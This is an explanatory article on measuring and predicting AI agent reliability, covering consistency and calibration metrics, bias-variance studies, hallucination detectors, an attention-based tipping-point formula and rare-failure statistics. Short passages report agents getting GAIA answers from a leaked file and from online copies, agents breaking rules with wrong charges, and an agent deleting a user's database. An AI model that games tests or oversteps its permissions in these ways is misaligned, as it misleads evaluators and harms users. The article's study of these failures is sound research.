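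### Twelve measures of an agent

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues use, in four groups.

The other consistency measures concern how an agent works. Two compare the kinds of action it takes on different runs and the order of those actions. Another compares its use of resources such as time and money. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages the results and calculates $e^{-\text{average}}$, so a score of 0.61 means the standard deviation is, on average, about half the mean. Consistency of this kind isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use.

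Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes are reworded instructions, new data formats, and faults in the agent's tools. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 54% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9.

The researchers measure predictability by having the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration is high if, for example, the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score covers both. To calculate it, the researchers rescale confidence to between 0 and 1, count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtract the average squared difference between confidence and result from 1. With a confidence of 0.9, the squared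 difference is 0.01 if the agent succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of those violations. The overall score excludes safety and averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

The overall score differs from reliability in the engineering sense, since an agent can score well while getting most answers wrong. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, Princeton's *Benchmark* lists one agent with an overall reliability of 0.82 that was right 25.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time and scored 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated their measures from accuracy. They argue that the classical definition of reliability needs an agreed notion of failure,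 a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and that agents currently lack all three. They describe their scores as a working set of measurements and don't claim to redefine reliability.

### What changed in two years

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

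The researchers planned to run each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations such as "w/" for "with". In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail or changed details such as date formats.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

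Some of this flatness comes from the scoring, since most agents' scores for handling tool faults and format changes were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. The fault test may also have been too easy. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but the published pseudocode then retries each one up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real code works this way, the agent has to handle an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

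The individual measures changed more. The table below compares an early model with two recent ones. Its τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GPT-5.2 column is for the model without extended reasoning.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
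|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GAIA: discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was right almost twice as often as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was nearly the same. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest consistency of the three because it nearly always failed. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2's, but about four-fifths of that gain came from better robustness, mainly to tool faults.

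The small rise in consistency on τ-bench is weak evidence of improvement. The figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the planned five, since 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order.

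Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent can therefore estimate its overall success rate well without knowing which tasks it has failed. Even on τ-bench, selecting the most confident answers did no better than selecting answers at random for most models.

Recent models also broke rules far less often. On τ-bench, Princeton's percentages work out to violations in 50 of 78 runs for Claude 3 Haiku, 4 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5. The remaining violations were almost as serious, with an average severity of 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes could affect these counts.

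Rewording GAIA questions still lowered accuracy, though by less in newer models. Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its normal accuracy on reworded questions, GPT-5.2 kept 73% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%.

### How far to trust these results

Two benchmarks cover very little of what people ask agents to do. The researchers also used only one *scaffold* per benchmark, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better scaffold might recheck results or recover from mistakes, and so change an agent's consistency even with the same model.

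Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw of tokens, so a product that uses a higher temperature may vary more than the agents did in these tests. But some of the variation in the tests may come from the test environment rather than the agent. GAIA agents browse the live web, where search results change, and τ-bench's simulated customer may phrase things differently on each run.

The Princeton researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in a folder they could open, and that some agents went directly to copies online. An agent that found a leaked answer on only some runs would look inconsistent, and its accuracy would be inflated. The researchers blocked access to the answers before publishing the final results. They also corrected the outcome-consistency formula after four readers pointed out that the original gave every task with mixed results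 a score of 0.

### Are capable models a "hot mess"?

Outcome consistency covers successes and failures together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at the errors and asked how many of them come from inconsistency. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. The spread here comes from asking one trained model the same question repeatedly, whereas in statistics textbooks it usually comes from training a model several times.

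For a task that a system either passes or fails, with a success probability of $p$, the split is

$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The variable system at the start of this section has an error of 0.2 on every task, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its incoherence is 80%. All of the fixed system's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0%. On pass-or-fail tasks, incoherence equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a first one fails.

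The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between runs, so part of the measured variance comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

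The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Even so, long reasoning may not cause the incoherence. A model could reason for longer because its answer is already uncertain. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

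The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

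Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models grew. The models produced their outputs without randomness, and the variance came from different starting points. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the variance of a chatbot asked the same question twice.

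Another difficulty is that incoherence can rise while a model improves. If a model's chance of success on every task goes from 10% to 90%, the variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 both before and after. But the error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so incoherence rises from 10% to 90%. Most users would much prefer the improved model.

This could explain some of the rise in incoherence with model size on the hardest questions, where a larger model may sometimes solve problems that a smaller one nearly always gets wrong. It is less likely to explain the link between incoherence and long reasoning, because the models were less accurate on those questions, which would tend to lower incoherence.

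### After a success and after a failure

Princeton's newer data can show both the chance that an agent fails a task it has just completed and the chance that it completes a task it has just failed. The average of $p(1-p)$ over all tasks equals $(1 - C_{\text{out}})/4$. After a correction for the small number of runs, dividing this average by accuracy gives the first probability, and dividing it by the error rate gives the second. The figures below assume five runs per question on GAIA and three per task on τ-bench.

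| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: fails after a success | 39% | 40% | 20% |
| GAIA: succeeds after a failure | 6% | 20% | 34% |
| τ-bench: fails after a success | 44% | 13% | 8% |
| τ-bench: succeeds after a failure | 11% | 19% | 31% |

As capability increased across these three models, a success became better evidence that the agent would succeed again, and a failure became weaker evidence that it would fail again. A larger share of failures was therefore erratic, even though there were fewer failures in total. This makes it harder to list tasks to avoid, but it helps people who rely on an agent for a task it has done before. However, a 20% chance of failing a question that the agent has just answered correctly is still high for unsupervised work.

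### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

The measurements support this only indirectly. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may simply have learned a false fact. High variance doesn't rule out a stable goal either, since a poker player who bluffs at random is still trying to win.

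The researchers believe their tasks had well-specified training objectives. They worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias will come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. The study's main models also date from 2025, and its comparison of model sizes stops well short of the largest models.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. If squared bias contributed 0.1 to the error and variance 0.3, averaging eight answers would cut the total from 0.4 to about 0.14. This works for questions but rarely for actions, because an agent usually can't repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the results.

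### Would enough capability settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that all these measures would be redundant for an agent that never fails, because it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they argue that better models will make the measures redundant only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as the models improve.

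The objection has some force even below perfect accuracy, because higher accuracy leaves less room for two agents to differ in consistency. Over many runs, an agent with an average success rate of $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1, but it is at least 0.36 at 80% and at least 0.96 at 99%.

Most of the agents in the study had accuracies at which consistency can differ widely from one agent to another. In the Princeton tracker, three agents with accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% had outcome-consistency scores of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. Their accuracy alone would not have shown which agent varied most between runs.

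Nor does high accuracy on a benchmark guarantee the same accuracy on reworded requests, which is why the researchers measure robustness separately.

An agent can have a consistency score close to 1 and still be too unreliable to do a large number of tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task scores 0.96, but has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent tasks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent whose work nobody reviews has to be much more reliable than an assistant whose suggestions a person checks first.

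## Can anyone tell in advance which answer will be wrong?

An agent that works without review would be much safer if something flagged its doubtful answers before anyone acted on them. The simplest approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence. Other methods compare several answers to the same question, or examine the numbers inside the model as it works. More ambitiously, two physicists have proposed a formula for how many good outputs a model will produce before it starts producing bad ones.

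### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence can be read from the model's reply alone, but a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and states 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, because every answer has the same score and nobody can use the scores to find the 20 wrong ones.

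A second model also gets 80 right. It gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and it gives 70% on the other 50 and gets 35 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 15 of its 20 errors are in the low-confidence half. If someone picks a right answer and a wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher score 42% of the time, and the two tie 47% of the time. Counting ties as half, the discrimination is 0.66.

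A model can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. A third model might assign 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its confidence in the wrong answers would be far too high, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough marked examples, a developer can work out that answers scored "90%" are right 75% of the time and relabel the scores. But relabelling can't improve discrimination if it leaves the answers ranked in the same order.

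### Declining to answer

A system can use a confidence score to answer some requests and pass the rest to a person. This is called *selective answering*. If $s$ is the score and the system answers only when $s$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(s \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective error} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge \tau).$$

Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective error is the error rate on those answers. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it reduces selective error only if the score can separate right answers from wrong ones.

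With a threshold of 80%, the second model above answers 50 questions and gets 5 wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to 10%. The first model can only answer all the questions or none of them. Withholding half of its answers at random would leave the expected error rate at 20%.

The second model improves by withholding 50 answers, but 35 of them would have been right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of wrong answers and of handling withheld questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a person can handle a withheld question for $2. If the model answers all 100 questions, its 20 errors cost $200. Withholding the low-confidence half costs $50 for the 5 remaining errors and $100 for the person's time, or $150 in total. Giving every question to the person also costs $200.

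At these prices, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. It can apply that rule only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real error rates.

Those error rates can change after the developer sets the threshold. If new kinds of question arrive and the high-confidence answers are right only 80% of the time, the selective error doubles to 20%. The system would still answer half of the questions, so the operator would see nothing unusual in its coverage. Conformal prediction, explained in the section on guarantees, can put a limit on error rates under stated conditions.

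A rating given after the task, as in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

### Comparing several answers

If a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, any one of those answers is probably wrong. A simple check is to ask the question several times and count the different answers. But "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same thing, so counting them as different answers would overstate the disagreement.

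Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model judges this.
3. Estimate the probability $p_k$ of each group, for example from its share of the answers.
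4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose seven of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean Canberra, it is 0, even if every answer has different wording. An operator would set a threshold and treat any question with a higher entropy as doubtful.

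Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The models dated from 2023.

The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this and aimed the method only at *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. The method detects variance but not bias, in the terms Hägele and colleagues use.

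Repeated errors could be a large share of all errors. The Princeton data in the previous section imply that when GPT-5.5 failed a GAIA question, it failed again on about two-thirds of second attempts. Some of those second answers may have been wrong in a new way, which semantic entropy would detect, so at most about two-thirds of failures repeat the same mistake.

Disagreement can also be harmless. Thinking Machines Lab's test produced two correct birthplaces for Richard Feynman, "Queens, New York" and "New York City". The first implies the second but not the reverse, so the two would go into separate groups. If the answers had split evenly between them, the entropy would have been 0.69 even though every answer was correct.

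Ten answers also take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and long answers are harder to compare because they may agree on some facts and differ on others. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrimination of 0.71 for semantic entropy on long answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.90 for a method that uses the model's internal numbers.

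### Reading the model's internal numbers

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate model that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong.

To build one, a developer gives the model many questions with known answers, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then fits a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in

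$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w \cdot h$ is a *dot product*, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a trained probe adds very little computation and can score every token as the model generates it. But the probe needs access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial systems don't have.

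A probe is a learned system, so it can rely on accidental cues. If the model got most questions about rivers wrong in the probe's training examples, the probe might learn to recognise rivers instead of errors. It would then do well on similar questions and badly on anything else. The main test of a probe is therefore whether it works on tasks it wasn't trained for.

The results so far are mixed. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict errors from a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted errors on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. They did much worse on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

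Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on tokens within answers, marking invented names, dates and citations. These probes did transfer to mathematics, where they helped detect wrong answers. Timing may explain the difference. A model may already lack a fact when it reads the question, whereas an arithmetic mistake can arise partway through the working, after a question-only probe has given its score.

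### A formula for when the output turns bad

All of these methods estimate whether a particular answer is wrong. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, want to predict how far a model will get before its output goes bad. In the plate example, engineers could calculate how many load cycles remained before a crack became critical. Johnson and Huo's $n^*$ would similarly give the number of good outputs left in a response or conversation before the first bad one.

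Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived the first version for a single basic *attention head*, a part of a language model that controls how much each earlier piece of text influences what comes next. The head represents each piece of text as a vector, or list of numbers, and takes the dot product of the latest vector with every vector so far. It turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the vectors. In the simplified theory, the next output is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

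The theory uses A for a neutral prompt, B for desirable content and D for undesirable content. Each letter can stand for a word or a whole class of sentences. For example, if A is "Is it flat?", asked about the Earth, B could be "Round" and D could be "Flat".

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give an example with the vectors A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). At first, the average is just A. Its dot product is 0.32 with B and 0.21 with D, so the model produces B.

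The new B then joins the text that the attention head averages. B's dot product with itself is 0.64, but its dot product with D is 0.72. Each good output therefore adds to D's chances, and A's share of the attention shrinks as more Bs appear. Eventually the output changes to D and stays there, because D's dot product with itself is 1.06.

The formula follows from adding up the two sides. Once the latest output is B, the attention on A is proportional to $e^{A \cdot B/T}$, and the attention on each B is proportional to $e^{B \cdot B/T}$, where $T$ is an "effective temperature" that depends on the model's design. A gives B a lead of $A \cdot B - A \cdot D$, while each B gives D a lead of $B \cdot D - B \cdot B$. The two sides balance at

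$$n^* = \frac{(A \cdot B - A \cdot D)\,e^{A \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\,e^{B \cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. For a longer conversation, the top line becomes a sum over everything in it. With an effective temperature of 1, the example gives

$$n^* = \frac{0.11\,e^{0.32}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} = 0.998,$$

which rounds up to 1. The model produces one good output and then turns bad.

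If the numerator is negative, the prompt already favours D, so $n^*$ is 0 and the first output is bad. If the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, B reinforces itself and the output never tips. Delayed tipping also requires D's vector to be longer than B's, because if they had the same length, B's dot product with D could never exceed its dot product with itself.

This example is very close to a boundary. The model produces D once A's share of the attention falls below 0.08/(0.11 + 0.08), or 42.11%, and after one B that share is 42.07%. If the second number in A were −0.31 instead of −0.30, the raw value would be 1.04 and the model would produce two good outputs before tipping. A tiny change in the prompt can therefore move the tipping point, even though the calculation is not random.

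Other content in the conversation can also change $n^*$. If the conversation contains A twice, the formula gives an $n^*$ of 2. Inserting two pieces of content with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which points partly towards D, lowers it to 1, while inserting two with (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to 4.

Johnson and Huo argued that being polite to a chatbot barely affects $n^*$, because words such as "please" have a dot product near zero with the content that matters. That may be true of a single attention head, but Sclar and colleagues' results on prompt format suggest it may not hold for full models.

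*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) also proposes a way to prevent tipping, called "gap cooling". The software would detect when the two leading candidates become too close and push them apart. Johnson and Huo report that this improved the performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a simple test.

### How well does the formula predict?

The formula is exact for a single basic attention head because it is the algebra of that head. A real language model has many heads and layers, and other components that transform the vectors between them, so the formula needs testing on complete models.

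Johnson and Huo asked six open models with 124 to 410 million parameters "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", for a total of 18 cases. A question about the capital of France served as a control. For each topic, they wrote six desirable and six undesirable phrases, ran them through the model, and averaged the vectors from its second-to-last layer to obtain B and D.

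After the model generated one token, the formula predicted whether the model's output would tip immediately or later. It was right in 16 of the 18 cases, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts immediate tipping.

That is a difference of only three cases. At best, the formula got every case right that the simple rule did, plus three more, and two equally good methods would produce a result like that one time in eight. The 18 cases are also far from independent, because they come from only three questions. When the researchers varied which of the six phrases they used, many individual cases no longer clearly favoured B or D.

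The test is also easier than it looks. The "observed" tipping point is the first step at which the average of the model's internal vectors has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The prediction of immediate tipping uses the same comparison after the same first token, so a correct prediction of this kind is close to being true by definition and doesn't show that the text itself became wrong or harmful.

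The researchers also checked the text separately by generating 704 sentences from the six models, including answers to the control question. Both Anthropic's Claude and human readers marked each sentence as good or bad. In 16 of the 18 cases, the sentences and the internal vectors gave the same result on whether bad content appeared. The formula's score was also 16 out of 18, but that is a separate result. A sentence counted as bad if it was incorrect, harmful, off-topic or garbled, so a very small model could "tip" just by becoming incoherent.

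Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", and the vectors put it on the wrong side. These were the only two cases without a bad sentence, so someone who expected every model to produce one would also have matched the sentences in 16 of 18 cases.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a larger, 12-billion-parameter model, Pythia-12B, which brought the total to 19 correct out of 21. Only three of the cases were new, since the other six models were the same as before. The paper compares this score with a coin toss, which would very rarely do so well. The rule that always predicts immediate tipping is harder to beat, and it would have scored between 13 and 16, depending on the three new cases.

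The same paper followed the internal vectors through Pythia-12B layer by layer. For the three loaded questions, D's lead over B grew to between 327 and 405 times its early-layer size. For the question about France, it grew to only 25 times its early-layer size. This suggests that the model builds up the contrast between B and D as it processes the question, though one control question is very little to compare with.

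Johnson and Huo also tested whether the formula holds when the other components of a language model are included. They put the simplified vectors through one complete layer, with 50 different sets of random weights. The formula predicted tipping at step 4, and on average it happened at step 5.1. But the weights that control attention differed only slightly from the ones the theory assumes, so this shows that the formula tolerates small departures from its assumptions. A trained model may depart from them much further.

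Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, call their account "extremely simplified" and compare it to using a paper plane to explain aviation. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, replaced the single-head model with one that can have any number of layers. In this model, each extra layer adds some of the original prompt back into the average, which delays tipping. They also removed everything except attention from GPT-2 and found that its output could still tip into repetition. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling couldn't have caused the repetition.

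That is reasonable evidence that attention alone can produce one kind of sudden failure. It is much weaker evidence that the formula can predict when a model people use will fail. The main scores concern whether tipping is immediate or delayed, but an operator who wanted a warning would need to know when tipping will happen.

### Do the wider claims hold?

The claims about the theory go well beyond these tests. In *The physics of AI hallucination*, an article based on an interview with Johnson, Hunter (2025) describes a formula that predicts "the exact moment" when a system will turn to fabrication. Johnson is more careful in the same article, saying "we're not saying this explains everything about these models". Huo and Johnson argue that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", and that this affects who is legally responsible for the harm.

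Nobody outside the companies can calculate $n^*$ for a closed commercial model, because the calculation requires the model's internal vectors, so the evidence for those models is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. They note that the rate varied by topic and that the same prompt could give mixed results. Both findings fit the formula, but they also fit almost any other account of AI failure.

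A second study by the group tested ten chatbots with questions about planning violent attacks. Johnson and Huo report harmful-response rates from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. They think harmful answers persist because safety training changes the positions of B and D but can't remove the competition between them. The results are compatible with that explanation, but the rate also varied greatly between products, and the researchers had no vectors to check the cause.

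The largest dataset comes from Stanford's "Delusional Spirals" project, which collected the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from 19 people. A chatbot message was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's message just before it was undesirable (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made no clear difference.

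This fits Johnson and Huo's theory that undesirable content makes more of it likely, which they published eleven months before the data came out. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Some conversations are about delusions from start to finish, so the share of bad messages so far helps identify those conversations. Bad messages clustered within conversations more than chance would predict, which points to some real persistence, but the correlation between one message and the next was only 0.09. The analysis used Stanford's labels for the messages, so it didn't test the vectors or the formula for $n^*$.

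The need to define D in advance limits the theory more than the size of the tests does. A company can write example phrases for dangers it already knows about, such as advice that encourages self-harm. Checking the vectors against those phrases could serve as an alarm even if the predicted number of steps were unreliable, and it takes only a few dot products per token.

The requirement is much harder to meet for ordinary factual mistakes. To warn that a model is about to name Sydney as Australia's capital, someone has to supply phrases for the right answer and the wrong one, which means they already know the answer. A developer could have protected Jason Lemkin's database this way only by foreseeing the danger of deletion, and could then have blocked the command instead. Stated confidence, semantic entropy and probes don't need a description of each wrong answer, although probes do need examples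 of past errors.

Negation is another problem for the proposed alarm. Safe answers often mention the thing they warn against, as in "do not take more than the stated dose". If the vectors put such sentences on the undesirable side, the alarm would flag some of the most responsible answers.

Johnson and Huo ran nearly all the published tests. The main independent work is Bhattacharjee and Lee's *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), which examined the attention heads of GPT-2. They used the physicists' description of attention to predict which token should lead, then suppressed the heads that fitted it best. The output probabilities shifted as they expected. This supports the description of attention on which the theory rests, but it doesn't test $n^*$, and no independent group seems to have published a test that does. A convincing test would compare the predicted step with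 the point where human readers first find an error, using hundreds of new questions on a large open model, with B and D fixed beforehand.

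## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

None of these methods flags every wrong answer, so anyone who relies on an AI system also needs to know how often it fails. Counting is enough to measure common failures. If a system fails 50 of 1,000 realistic tests, its failure rate is probably close to 5%. Rare failures are harder to measure because a short test may not produce any, which makes the system look like one that never fails.

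### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests. If its probability of failure on demand is $p$, the chance of that result was $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any value of $p$ that would have made the result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

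A buyer should compare the failure rate they can accept with this upper bound, not with the observed rate. Zhao gives a made-up example of a customer-support system that must fail seriously in no more than 2.5% of conversations. The observed rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence isn't strong enough to accept the system.

The rule also assumes that whoever marks the tests notices every failure. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

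### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously at a constant hazard, the same reasoning bounds the failure rate at $3/T$ per hour after $T$ hours without a failure. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running side by side would need about 342 years, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

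Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two ways to reduce the testing needed to show that failures are extremely rare. Developers could fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement, but predicting extremely low failure rates would still take far too much testing. They could also run several separately written programs and use the majority's output. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do would again take an impractical amount of testing.

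Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures should lead someone to expect. If they start out considering every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for $T$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 10,000, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, could add some confidence, but nowhere near enough for such extreme claims.

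A popular chatbot handles requests much faster than an aircraft accumulates flight hours. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so it would handle three billion in a little over a day. But the system is already in use by then, and nobody can check three billion answers by hand. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that affects one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

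### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. An assessor may have other reasons to trust a system, such as a careful design or a good record with earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the tests, but it normally requires a *prior*, a full description of how likely the assessor considered each possible failure rate before testing, which few people could honestly provide.

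*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less of the assessor, who states only one or two limited beliefs. It uses the prior least favourable to the system among those that fit these beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out an early form of the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system has its best chance of passing the tests. After $n$ tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

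$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}.$$

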